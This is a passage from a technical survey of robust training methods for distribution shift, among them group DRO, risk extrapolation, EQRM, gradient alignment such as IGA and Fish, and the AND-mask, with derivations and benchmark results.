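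Models also overfit small groups more. In the strongly regularized Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group but by only 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the group's size and C is a hyperparameter. With C = 2, a group of 56 images has 0.27 added to its loss, so its training loss must be lower than a larger group's for the two totals to be equal. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points.

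For convex losses, a fixed set of group weights could in principle give the same solution as group DRO, because some fixed weighting always has that solution among its minimizers. For other losses, there may be no such weighting. The usual choice, sampling every group equally often, came fairly close to group DRO on images. After a wider hyperparameter search, it reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, against 91.4% for group DRO, and 83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below pooled training.

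All of these experiments used ResNet-50 and BERT, which were standard in 2019 but are now old. Validation data also helped with tuning. The Waterbirds validation set showed each type of bird equally often on land and on water, and the wider search stopped training at the point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Sagawa and colleagues expected tuning to be noisier if the validation data were as skewed as the training data.

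### The standard deviation as a worst case

A model trained with group DRO still relies on color in Colored MNIST when the groups are whole environments. Risk extrapolation avoids this by allowing negative weights on the environments' risks, and Xie and colleagues show that this is closely related to penalizing the standard deviation of the risks.

Let R̄ be the average of the m training risks and s their standard deviation (dividing by m). Write each environment's weight as 1/m + vₑ. The weights add up to 1, so the vₑ add up to 0, and subtracting R̄ from every risk changes nothing in the second sum:

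Σ wₑRₑ = R̄ + Σ vₑ(Rₑ − R̄)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most the length of the vector v times the length of the vector of deviations Rₑ − R̄, which is √m · s. Now allow every v of length up to λ/√m. The allowed weights form a ball around equal weights, and the worst case over the ball is

R̄ + λ · s.

The weights that produce it are

wₑ = (1/m) · [1 + λ(Rₑ − R̄)/s].

Each environment's weight thus rises or falls in proportion to how far its risk lies from the average. The environment with the lowest risk, R_low, gets the smallest weight. If the weights must also stay above a bound w_min, the result remains exact as long as this smallest weight does so, which means

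λ ≤ (1 − m · w_min) · s/(R̄ − R_low).

For larger λ, the expression R̄ + λs is only an upper limit on the true worst case.

With two environments, s is half the gap between the risks, so s and R̄ − R_low are the same number. Nonnegative weights therefore allow λ up to exactly 1, where the objective equals the higher of the two risks. That is group DRO. In Colored MNIST the color rule has an average error of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while the shape rule has 0.25 and 0:

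| Multiple λ | Weights for the color rule (worse, better environment) | Color only | Shape only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (pooled training) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1 (group DRO) | 1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2, −1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Shape is preferable only when λ exceeds 2, which requires a negative weight on the better environment. Mixtures of the two environments have no negative weights, so minimizing the worst risk over them never leads to choosing shape.

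Xie and colleagues say their method, which minimizes R̄ + λs, is equivalent to MM-REx, the minimax form of risk extrapolation. This is true for two environments, but with three or more, the λ that makes the two objectives equal can depend on the model. For example, MM-REx gives the same score to the two earlier models, which have risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 and of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30. For R̄ + λs to equal the highest risk, λ has to be 1.22 for the first model and 1.41 for the second, so no single λ reproduces group DRO for both.

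### A rule for choosing the multiple

Most penalty weights have no natural scale. Xie and colleagues offer a way to choose λ in advance, by treating the m training environments as random draws from a wider population of environments. With many draws, the average training risk has an approximately normal distribution around the population's average risk, with a standard deviation of about s/√m. So R̄ + λs exceeds the population average with a probability of about Φ(λ√m), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a probability of 97.5%, the rule is

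λ = 1.96/√m.

The multiple is 1.39 with two training environments and 1.13 with three. On Colored MNIST, a multiple of 1.39 gives color a score of 0.22 and shape a score of 0.25, so the rule keeps color, which has the lower score. Adding more environments only makes the multiple smaller.

The reason is that the rule targets a cautious upper limit on the average risk over environments, and in Colored MNIST, relying on color does give the lower average risk if future environments resemble the training ones. The normal approximation is also unreliable with only two or three sampled environments. Xie and colleagues tried the rule on two image collections with three training environments each, and its differences from pooled training and group DRO were mostly within the variation between runs. Their successful Colored MNIST runs did not use this rule.

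### Between the average and the worst case

A hospital buying a diagnostic model cares about the risk at that hospital, and the average over all hospitals is not much comfort if its own result is bad. But planning for the worst conceivable hospital may be too pessimistic. Quantile risk minimization, from Eastwood and colleagues, takes a position between the two. It assumes that environments are draws from some distribution and minimizes the risk level t that a new environment will stay under with probability α:

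minimize t subject to P(Rₑ(f) ≤ t) ≥ α

Setting α = 1 gives the worst-case risk, ignoring environments of probability zero. Setting α = 0.5 gives the median risk, and minimizing it is the same as minimizing the average risk if the median and average are equal for every model.

Since the distribution of risks is unknown, the practical algorithm, EQRM, estimates it. It places a small bell curve on each training risk, adds the curves up, and reads off the α-quantile. This smoothing puts some probability above the highest training risk, so the estimate can extrapolate beyond it. Without smoothing, α = 1 would return the highest training risk, as group DRO does.

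A simpler version fits one normal distribution to the training risks. The objective then becomes

R̄ + Φ⁻¹(α) · σ̂,

where σ̂ is the standard deviation computed with m − 1 instead of m. It has the same form as the objective of Xie and colleagues, but the multiple for 97.5% is now 1.96 however many environments there are, because it concerns the next environment and not the average of all of them. On Colored MNIST that changes the answer. Color has σ̂ = 0.07 and scores 0.15 + 1.96 × 0.07 = 0.29, so shape wins with 0.25. The switch comes at an α of about 92%.

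The probability given by the normal fit is not believable in this example. The color rule errs 90% of the time in the test environment, which is more than ten standard deviations above its training average. Under the normal fit, such an environment is practically impossible. The method picks the right rule because it penalizes the spread of errors across training environments, even though it did not predict the reversal.

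Eastwood and colleagues compared EQRM with group DRO on Colored MNIST. After initial training on pooled data, EQRM reached 71.4% accuracy in the test environment and group DRO reached 29.0%. EQRM reached only 53.4% when it started from random weights.

### Recovering the causes as α approaches 1

As α rises toward 1, the normal version of quantile risk minimization forces the training risks to become equal. The proof compares its solution f with any predictor f₀ that already has the same risk r₀ in every environment:

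1. The spread of f₀ is zero, so its objective is just r₀.
2. The solution f does at least as well, so R̄ + Φ⁻¹(α) · σ̂ ≤ r₀, where R̄ and σ̂ belong to f.
3. With a loss that is never negative, R̄ is at least 0. Hence σ̂ ≤ r₀/Φ⁻¹(α).
4. As α approaches 1, Φ⁻¹(α) grows without limit and σ̂ goes to zero, while R̄ stays at or below r₀.

The limit is therefore a predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is equal across environments. Eastwood and colleagues prove a similar result for the bell-curve version under certain choices of curve width. Their theorem on minimal invariant-risk predictors gives conditions under which this predictor has the true causal coefficients in a linear model.

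Those conditions can require less data than earlier theorems did. It is enough to have one baseline environment and, for each input, one environment in which an intervention fixes that input at a value other than its usual mean. The theorem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* requires three interventions per input. No interventions are needed if none of the inputs is an effect of the label and the inputs vary enough for ordinary regression to separate their contributions.

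Eastwood and colleagues checked the limit in a simulation where the label had one cause and one effect. They used 1,000 environments and varied the noise in the effect between them. As α rose, the coefficient on the cause moved toward 1 and the coefficient on the effect moved toward 0.

However, convergence can require values of α that aren't meaningful as probabilities. If r₀ is 0.25, the bound above guarantees a spread below 0.025 only once the multiple reaches 10, which requires an α within 10⁻²³ of 1. At that point α is just an ordinary penalty weight. V-REx has the same limit, but a fixed α doesn't correspond to a fixed V-REx weight β. Matching the two objectives for a given model gives β = m · Φ⁻¹(α)/σ̂, so the equivalent β rises as the risks get closer together.

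### Many environments: camera traps and molecules

α works as a probability only if there are many environments and the training and test environments come from the same distribution. Eastwood and colleagues suggest collecting data that way. For example, one could train on 100 randomly selected US hospitals with a chosen α, deploy to all US hospitals, and expect success at roughly a fraction α of them.

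Their closest real test is iWildCam, a set of animal photographs with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. These are the test risks from 2022, where lower is better:

| Method | Average | 90th percentile of cameras | Worst camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

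Group DRO did worse than pooled training even on the worst camera, where it is supposed to do well. A plausible reason is that the highest of 243 risks depends on one camera at a time, which may be unusual or have few pictures. EQRM improved on pooled training throughout the table, including on average, which is more than its theory guarantees. Eastwood and colleagues warn that the 48 test cameras could be an unrepresentative sample.

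On a dataset of molecules with more than 43,000 test environments, EQRM with α = 0.99 had a lower risk than pooled training at every reported quantile from the 25th percentile up. Most of the gains were small. The median risk fell from 0.017 to 0.014, and the 90th percentile from 0.13 to 0.11. The risk in the worst environment fell much more, from 16.04 to 7.16, while the average risk rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053.

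### Group DRO in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work tries to stop the weights from piling up on one group. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the group weights have moved from a reference distribution. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) does the same for speech models, with equal weights as the reference. In that case the inner maximum has a closed form:

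max over w of [Σ w_gR_g − τ · KL(w ‖ equal weights)] = τ · log[(1/m) · Σ exp(R_g/τ)]

As τ goes to zero, the softer objective becomes the highest risk. For large τ it is about R̄ + Var/(2τ), the average risk plus a small variance penalty like V-REx's. But its value always lies between the average and the highest risk, so on the two Colored MNIST environments the value for color never exceeds 0.20, and shape never has a lower value than color. The softer objective makes training steadier but still covers only mixtures of the training groups.

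In language models, group DRO is now mostly used to direct training toward hard material. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how often at least one of eight sampled answers was correct, and regrouped them as the model improved. They gave larger updates to groups with a high recent loss, using exponential weights much like those in the 2019 algorithm.

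The share of benchmark problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the 4-billion model, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the 8-billion model. The baseline was the same reinforcement learning method with uniform weights, and these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% for the baseline, 37.7% for a version of group DRO with class-based groups, and 39.6% for the new version. The new version spread its weight over about 24 groups, compared with about 12 for the class-based version.

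These gains are useful, but the groups differ in difficulty, not in where the data came from. Making an algebra problem harder doesn't make a shortcut stop working, so the results are weak evidence about spurious features.

*STaR-DRO* (2026) applies a similar approach to supervised fine-tuning. It tracks which groups stay difficult over time and caps their extra weight, and it suggests extending the method to preference optimization and reasoning. The theory is at a much earlier stage. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives guarantees for a single neuron when the labels can be arbitrary. It leaves to future work whether its group weights could compete with current methods for choosing the data mix in language-model pretraining.

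## Aligning the average gradients of environments

Gradient alignment compares the directions in which the environments would move the model's weights, whereas risk extrapolation and group DRO compare risks. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the risks in two environments, and let g₁·g₂ be their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries). A small gradient step of size α on environment 1 alone changes the risk in environment 2 by about −α · (g₁·g₂). If the inner product is positive, a small step that trains on one environment also lowers the risk in the other, which suggests that the model is learning something the environments have in common. If it is negative, the step raises the risk in the other environment.

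Colored MNIST has this conflict, as a model with a single weight shows. The weight sets the probability p that the model gives to the label matching the color. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the risk in an environment is p minus the rate at which color agrees with the label there, so it is p − 0.9 in one training environment and p − 0.8 in the other. Pooled training stops at p = 0.85, where the derivatives are −0.05 and +0.05 and average to zero only because they have opposite signs.

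### Squared distance and inner product

Inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA) penalizes the squared distance between gradients, while a method named Fish rewards their inner product. A line of algebra connects the two:

‖g₁ − g₂‖² = ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² − 2 · (g₁·g₂)

The squared distance thus contains the inner product, but it also charges for the length of the gradients. In the one-weight color model this makes a large difference:

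| Probability p | Gradients | Average loss | Squared distance | Inner product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | −0.05, +0.05 | 0.42 | 0.01 | −0.0025 |
| 0.50 (ignores color) | −0.40, −0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | −0.80, −0.70 | 1.97 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

The squared distance does not depend on the model, so penalizing it has no effect here. The inner product is larger for a model that ignores color than for one that relies on it, but it is larger still for a model that is badly wrong, because that model's gradients are large and point in similar directions across environments. If the objective is the average loss minus three times the inner product, the model with p = 0.10 already scores better than the one that ignores color.

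The squared distance works as a penalty if the model has an extra layer. Suppose the color signal passes through two weights u and v in sequence. The derivatives with respect to u and v are then v · (p − a) and u · (p − a), where a is the agreement rate, and the squared distance is 0.01 · (u² + v²). The penalty acts like weight decay on the color path and pushes both weights to zero. Once they reach zero, the weights that carry shape add nothing to the penalty, because shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments.

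### When the invariant predictor is the best one

IGA came out of a more theoretical question. In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) asked when an invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk over all possible environments. Let h(X) be the invariant feature that this predictor uses.

Their answer is the controllability condition. Every possible environment must have a modified version, also possible, in which the rest of the input adds nothing to h(X) for predicting the label. The distribution of h(X) must be the same in both versions. Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass, with wind in its fur. A studio could reproduce the wind and the light in front of a green screen. The dog would look the same, but the background would no longer help predict the label.

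The proof is short:

1. Take any rival predictor f and any environment e, and let e′ be the modified version of e.
2. In e′, h(X) holds all the useful information, so f can't beat the invariant predictor there.
3. The invariant predictor has the same risk in e′ as in e, because h(X) and the label have the same joint distribution in both.
4. So for every environment e, there is one in which f does at least as badly as the invariant predictor does in e. The worst-case risk of f is therefore at least as high.

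The condition depends on which environments count as possible. If photographers only find animals in their natural habitats, the background always helps identify them, so ignoring it is a mistake. The animal's appearance is no longer an invariant feature if the possible environments include total darkness.

To get a predictor they can train, Koyama and Yamaguchi define the maximal invariant predictor, which uses the invariant feature that has the most mutual information with the label. This predictor has the lowest worst-case risk if some invariant feature meets the controllability condition and all invariant features are functions of a single invariant feature.

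### From invariance to the variance of gradients

Koyama and Yamaguchi then use an idea from model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains networks to adapt to a new task in a few gradient steps. They represent the predictor for environment e by a shared network after one gradient step on that environment, with weights θ − α · gₑ. The common predictor uses the average gradient ḡ in place of gₑ. If the feature is invariant, the two predictors should make the same predictions.

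For small α, the gap between them is easy to work out. The environment's own step lowers its risk by about α · ‖gₑ‖², and the common step lowers it by about α · (gₑ·ḡ). Averaged over environments, the difference is

α · [average of ‖gₑ‖² − ‖ḡ‖²],

which is α times the variance of the gradients across environments, summed over all weights. The IGA objective is therefore

average of Rₑ(θ − α · ḡ) + λ · Var(g₁, …, gₘ).

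With two environments, the variance is a quarter of the squared distance between the gradients.

Koyama and Yamaguchi also offer a bound on the risk over the same kind of extrapolated mixtures as MM-REx. The bound needs the size of the gradient differences over a whole region of weights, though, and they replace this with its value at one point. That loses the guarantee, since two risks can have equal gradients at one point and still be far apart. (This has an upside. With squared-error loss, extra label noise in one environment adds a constant to its risk and leaves the gradient unchanged, so IGA doesn't punish a model for it as V-REx does.)

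### The linear example

Let X₁ be standard normal noise, let Y be X₁ plus noise, and let X₂ be ε · Y plus noise, with every noise variance equal to 1. Only ε changes between environments. The predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ has the risk

(1 − w₁ − εw₂)² + (1 − εw₂)² + w₂²,

and its derivatives are

- 2(w₁ + εw₂ − 1) with respect to w₁
- 2(εw₁ + (2ε² + 1)w₂ − 2ε) with respect to w₂.

The derivative with respect to w₁ is the same in every environment only if w₂ = 0. The derivative with respect to w₂ is then 2ε(w₁ − 2), which varies with ε unless w₁ = 2. The gradient variance is therefore zero only at the weights (2, 0), where the gradient in every environment is (2, 0). A gradient step of size α from there gives the predictor (2 − 2α) · X₁. The risk is lowest at α = 0.5, which gives the causal predictor, X₁.

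Even the causal predictor has nonzero gradient variance. At (1, 0) the gradient is (0, −2ε), because using X₂ would still reduce the risk in each environment, by an amount that depends on ε. The V-REx penalty is zero at (1, 0), since the risk there is 1 in every environment. IGA reaches the causal predictor only because of the extra half step. Without it, a very strong penalty would leave the predictor at 2X₁, whose risk of 2 is no better than always predicting zero.

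In their image experiments, however, Koyama and Yamaguchi set α to 0 because training it along with the network was often unstable. The method still worked, possibly because turning off the spurious path in a deeper network can bring the gradient variance to zero without any extra step, as in the two-layer calculation above.

### IGA on Colored MNIST

Koyama and Yamaguchi tested IGA on Colored MNIST and on an extended version with a blue channel. In the extended version, the chance that the label disagrees with the digit's shape is 25% when blue is off and 75% when it is on. A good predictor therefore uses the shape and reverses the prediction on blue images. The share of blue images was 30–40% in training but ranged from 0 to 100% at test, so a method that requires features to have the same distribution in every environment would discard the blue signal.

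These are accuracies in the worst environment, in percent, from 2020:

| Method | Colored MNIST | Extended version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IGA | 62.0 ± 1.5 | 59.4 ± 1.3 |
| IRM | 59.2 ± 1.1 | 43.0 ± 8.0 |
| Pooled training | 17.2 ± 2.9 | 17.6 ± 2.9 |
| Perfect shape-only rule | 75 | 25 |

On the original task, IGA is slightly ahead of IRM, and both are well short of 75%. On the extended task, no rule based on shape alone can get near 59.4%, so the network must have learned to use blue while mostly ignoring red and green.

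IGA's results were less impressive on a set of small linear problems. With five training environments, IGA had zero test error on one type of problem, compared with 0.46 for IRM, but pooled training's error was also only 0.03 or less. On another type, IGA had an error of 0.36 and pooled training 0.37.

The main practical obstacle is batch size. Networks normally train on small random batches, and a gradient estimated from n examples is noisy. If V₁ and V₂ are the total variances of the single-example gradients in two environments, the expected squared distance between the estimates is

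‖g₁ − g₂‖² + (V₁ + V₂)/n.

With small batches, the extra term can outweigh the part the penalty is meant to measure. (Fishr deliberately compares that spread.) Koyama and Yamaguchi used the full dataset at every step because they could not train a good predictor with smaller batches. They say this rules out datasets like CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The inner product doesn't have this bias, because independent noise in the two estimates averages out.

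### Fish: stepping through the environments in turn

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, subtract the inner product from the average risk. For two environments:

L = (R₁ + R₂)/2 − γ · (g₁·g₂)

Minimizing this directly requires the derivative of g₁·g₂, which is H₁g₂ + H₂g₁, where H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives of the two risks. This is expensive for a large network. Fish approximates it using ordinary gradients only:

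1. Make a copy of the weights.
2. Go through the environments in random order. For each one, take a gradient step of size α on the copy, using a batch from that environment.
3. Move the original weights a fraction of the way toward the copy, and repeat.

The trick is that each step starts from where the previous one ended. If environment 1 comes first, the copy moves by −αg₁. The gradient in environment 2 at the new point is about g₂ − αH₂g₁, so the total movement is

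−α(g₁ + g₂) + α²H₂g₁.

With the opposite order, the last term is α²H₁g₂. The average of the last term over the two orders is α²/2 times the derivative of g₁·g₂, so it moves the copy toward weights where the gradients' inner product is larger. Shi and colleagues found this method about ten times faster than optimizing the inner product directly.

A drawback is that the inner step size α also sets the penalty's strength γ. Matching terms for two environments gives γ = α/4. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on real data, α ranged from 0.000002 to 0.001, so with plain gradient steps the push toward agreement is very weak unless the gradients change quickly. They also tried a version with a separate weight on this term and found that changing the weight made little difference.

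### A minimum that all environments share

If some setting of the weights minimizes the risk in every training environment at once, all the gradients there are zero, and so are their squared distance and inner product. The derivatives of both quantities are also zero, so neither penalty moves the weights away from that setting. Large networks often come close to this situation because they can fit every training example.

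Shi and colleagues built a linear example around it, with four binary features:

- In half the examples, every feature is 0 and the label is 0.
- In 40%, the label is 1, feature 1 is present, and so is one extra feature: feature 2 in training environment 1, feature 3 in training environment 2 and feature 4 at test.
- In the last 10%, only feature 1 is present, and the label is 1 in 30% of these cases.

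Predicting 1 whenever feature 2 or 3 is present is correct 97% of the time in both training environments but only 57% of the time at test. Predicting from feature 1 is correct 93% of the time in every environment. Pooled training learned the first rule. Shi and colleagues point out that IGA does not push the model away from this rule, because it is the best solution in each training environment separately.

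Fish reached 93% in both training and test. But its inner product is also zero at the shared minimum, so the explanation must involve other points on the loss surface. Maximizing the inner product favors points where the gradients are large and agree, which are points where training hasn't finished. The learned weights are consistent with this explanation. Fish put 0.4 on feature 1 and 0.2 on each of features 2 and 3, while pooled training put 2.8 on feature 1 and 3.3 on each of the other two.

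Minimizing the objective as written can move the parameters away from the minimum of the risks. If both risks are hθ²/2, subtracting γ times the inner product of their gradients from the average risk gives (hθ²/2) · (1 − 2γh), which falls without limit as θ grows if γ exceeds 1/(2h). Shi and colleagues divided the inner product by the gradients' lengths when they optimized it directly, to keep the gradients from exploding.

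### What Fish achieved

CDSprites is an artificial task in which the model tells squares from ovals. Each training environment has its own two colors, one for each shape, and at test time the colors are random. A network can fit all the training data by memorizing which color goes with which shape, so memorization is another shared minimum. Every method reached 100% training accuracy. With ten environments, Fish got 100% at test time and pooled training got 50%, no better than guessing. Pooled training needed about 40 environments to reach 95%.

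A likely reason is that learning "pink means square" doesn't help in an environment without pink, while learning the shape helps in every environment. The gradients therefore align on shape from the start, and the result depends on the route training takes to a perfect fit. When Shi and colleagues filled the batches at random instead of by environment, Fish also fell to 50%.

On real data the gains were smaller. These are results from 2021 on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts:

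| Dataset and measure | Fish | Pooled training | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PovertyMap, correlation | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 74.7 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| FMoW, worst region | 34.6 | 32.8 | 31.4 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 72.8 | 56.0 | 69.1 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Amazon, 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

Fish's big gain over pooled training is on CivilComments, a task of spotting toxic comments. Fish grouped the comments by demographic identity and toxicity, so group DRO is the better comparison because it also uses group labels. Fish beats it by less than four points. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue scans from five hospitals, the starting point mattered more than the method. Fish started from a model partly trained on the pooled data. In a separate comparison, Fish's test accuracy was 79.1% when that model had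 seen a tenth of the data and 63.5% when it had finished training.

Fish did not beat pooled training on the two datasets with the most environments, iWildCam with 324 cameras and Amazon with 7,676 reviewers. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the number of environments. On DomainBed, a suite that tests methods under one protocol, Fish averaged 67.1% and pooled training averaged 67.0%.

### Searching for agreement early in training

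If the path of training matters more than its endpoint, it makes sense to intervene early. Ballas and Diou (2025), in *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization*, found on one image collection that the environments' gradients agree at the start of pooled training and then diverge. Their method tries small random changes to the weights instead of adding a penalty to the loss. It starts after about 100 ordinary steps, and keeps a change if the least similar pair of environments becomes more similar in gradient direction and the loss doesn't rise by 0.1 or more. Normal training resumes after 100 batches of this.

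Ballas and Diou justify the search by arguing that a model can be invariant only if its gradients are equal across environments, but this isn't true in general. In the linear example above, the causal predictor ignores the environment completely, yet its gradients differ. Even when a model's predictions ignore a feature, its gradients can still depend on how much using that feature would reduce the risk.

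The search still did fairly well, averaging 66.3% accuracy with a ResNet-50 on five DomainBed datasets, against 63.9% for both pooled training and Fish. Adding it to other methods usually helped too, by 1.0 point for V-REx and 1.4 for group DRO over four of the datasets, but it lowered IRM's accuracy by 2.1 points. The search takes a lot of computation, though, because trying 250 changes on each of 100 batches requires 25,000 extra sets of gradients, while ordinary training on most of these datasets takes 5,000 steps.

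Other recent work addresses computation and stability. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) treats IRM, gradient matching and Hessian matching as cases of one theory, and aligns gradients and Hessians with a closed-form formula that avoids repeated backpropagation. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that matching gradients by either distance or inner product makes training swing between environments. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) says that most work in the field overlooks how unevenly training updates different weights.

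In 2026, Ballas and Diou, in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, worked out how much gradient disagreement should cost. They assume that K training environments come at random from the same population as future ones. For a model with one weight, the expected excess risk is then about

s²/(2Kh) + σ²h/2,

where s² is the variance of the environments' gradients at the best weight, h is the average curvature of the loss there, and σ² is the variance of random noise in the final weight. Disagreement does more harm when the loss is flat, because a small pull then moves the minimum a long way. Noise does more harm when it is steep. Neither term limits the other, so a method that reduces only one of them can leave the other large.

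Their new method, SAGE, looks for flat regions and adds random noise to the training steps when the gradients disagree. Starting from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, it averaged 78.9% accuracy on the same five datasets, compared with 77.1% for their earlier search and 75.5% for pooled training. Fish's five scores average 76.3%. But gradient agreement seems to explain little of SAGE's lead. On the one dataset where Ballas and Diou tested the effect of removing each component, removing the noise lowered accuracy only from 87.1% to 86.8%.

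## Updating only the weights on which environments agree

IGA and Fish compare whole gradient vectors across environments, whereas a gradient mask treats each weight separately and doesn't change the training loss. *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) proposed the AND-mask, which updates a weight only if enough environments would move it in the same direction.

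### Shortcuts stitched together

Their example is two second-hand books of chess puzzles. In one, a previous owner drew red arrows that give away the moves, and in the other, someone wrote the solutions by hand. A learner can solve every puzzle by following the arrows in the first book and reading the notes in the second, but this doesn't help with a third book that has no markings. A learner who had only the first book would never have learned to look for handwriting.

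Pooled training can easily produce such a combination, because the average gradient includes any pattern that helps in at least one environment. Parascandolo and colleagues compare this to a logical OR and call the result a "patchwork" solution. They want a logical AND, which keeps a pattern only if it helps in every environment.

Their inconsistency score measures how much of a patchwork a solution is. Let θ* be the weights at the end of training. For each environment e, let Nₑ be the connected region around θ* where that environment's risk stays within a small ε of its value at θ*. Judging by environment e alone, every point in Nₑ is about as good as θ*. The score is the largest gap between two environments' risks in any of these regions:

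I(θ*) = max over pairs e, e′ of [max over θ in Nₑ of |Rₑ′(θ) − Rₑ(θ)|]

Parascandolo and colleagues illustrate a high score with a tiny network that fits a staircase-shaped curve. Environment A contains the left half of the curve and environment B the right half, and each of the two hidden units produces one step. Changing the second unit's output weight from 1 to −0.5 barely affects the fit in A but ruins it in B. (Fishr later extended this score.)

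### Arithmetic and geometric means of curvature

Near a minimum that two environments share, the score depends on the curvature of their losses. Suppose both risks are zero at θ* and the Hessians there are diagonal, with these entries:

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Determinant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment A | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Environment B | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.276 |
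| Geometric mean | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.05 |

Moving in direction 1 until A's risk reaches ε raises B's risk to 20ε, so the inconsistency score is 19ε. The arithmetic mean does not reflect this difference, because it would be the same if both environments had a curvature of 0.525 in both directions. The geometric mean would also be 0.525 in that case, but it is much lower here.

The determinants of the two means differ by a factor of 5.5. Parascandolo and colleagues state that the score is at most 2ε times the square of this factor, but their derivation supports only 4ε times the square. With direction 1 alone, the score is still 19ε, which exceeds the stated bound of 11ε.

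In this quadratic setting, each entry of an environment's gradient is the curvature times the distance from the minimum. Using the entry-by-entry geometric mean of the gradients therefore slows training in directions where the curvatures differ and leaves the speed unchanged where they match.

### The AND-mask rule

The geometric mean is awkward in practice. It is undefined when gradients have different signs, and a single zero stops the update. Adam, a popular optimizer, also rescales each weight's step, so most of the information in the mean's size would be lost anyway. The AND-mask keeps only a test of the signs. With d environments and gradient entries g₁, …, g_d for a particular weight, the update goes ahead if

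|sign(g₁) + … + sign(g_d)| ≥ τ · d,

and it then uses the ordinary average gradient. Otherwise that weight's gradient becomes zero. The threshold τ runs from 0, which is pooled training, to 1, which requires unanimity.

With four environments and τ = 0.5, the signs must sum to at least 2 in absolute value. Three plus signs and one minus sign give 2, so the update passes. An even split gives 0, so the mask blocks it.

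The mask is meant to suppress patterns that environments don't share, and pure noise is the extreme case. Suppose each of n weights has an independent, standard normal gradient in each of d environments. The average gradient then has an expected squared length of n/d. With a threshold above zero, the masked gradient's expected squared length is at most of order n/cᵈ, where 1 < c ≤ 2, so it shrinks exponentially with the number of environments.

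At τ = 1, the chance that a weight passes is 2/2ᵈ. This is 0.2% with ten environments but 25% with three, so the mask is a much weaker filter on datasets with few training environments.

### Spirals, random labels and CoinRun

The main test in 2020 was an artificial task with 32 training environments. Two features place each example on one of two intertwined spirals, which determine the label everywhere. The other 32 features are shortcuts. In each environment they hold a random vector specific to that environment, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. Because there are as many shortcut features as environments, a single straight boundary can classify all the training data without using the spirals. At test time, the shortcut features are random.

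The AND-mask was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy. Networks with standard regularizers stayed near chance, and in a separate experiment pooled training did not succeed until it had 1,024 environments. Parascandolo and colleagues also shuffled each group of features in turn to separate the gradients that each group produces. In an untrained network, the average gradient correlated with the gradient from the spirals at only about 0.4. As τ approached 1, most of the gradient left by the mask came from the spirals.

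A second experiment used random labels on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained in batches of 80 images and treated each image as its own environment. An ordinary network memorized the random labels, but a mask with even a low threshold quickly hindered memorization. With the correct labels, networks learned and generalized both with and without the mask.

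They then randomized 25% of the labels and used τ = 0.2, which requires a split of at least 48 to 32 within a batch. Pooled training memorized the wrong labels, and its test accuracy peaked early and then fell. The masked network mostly predicted the true classes of the mislabeled images, and its test accuracy rose slowly but steadily. This is good evidence that the mask reduces memorization, but the experiment involves no shift between training and test data. *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization* (Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a later, related method that discards the whole gradient of a small batch if its direction differs too much from the others. This method also reduced memorization of noisy labels.

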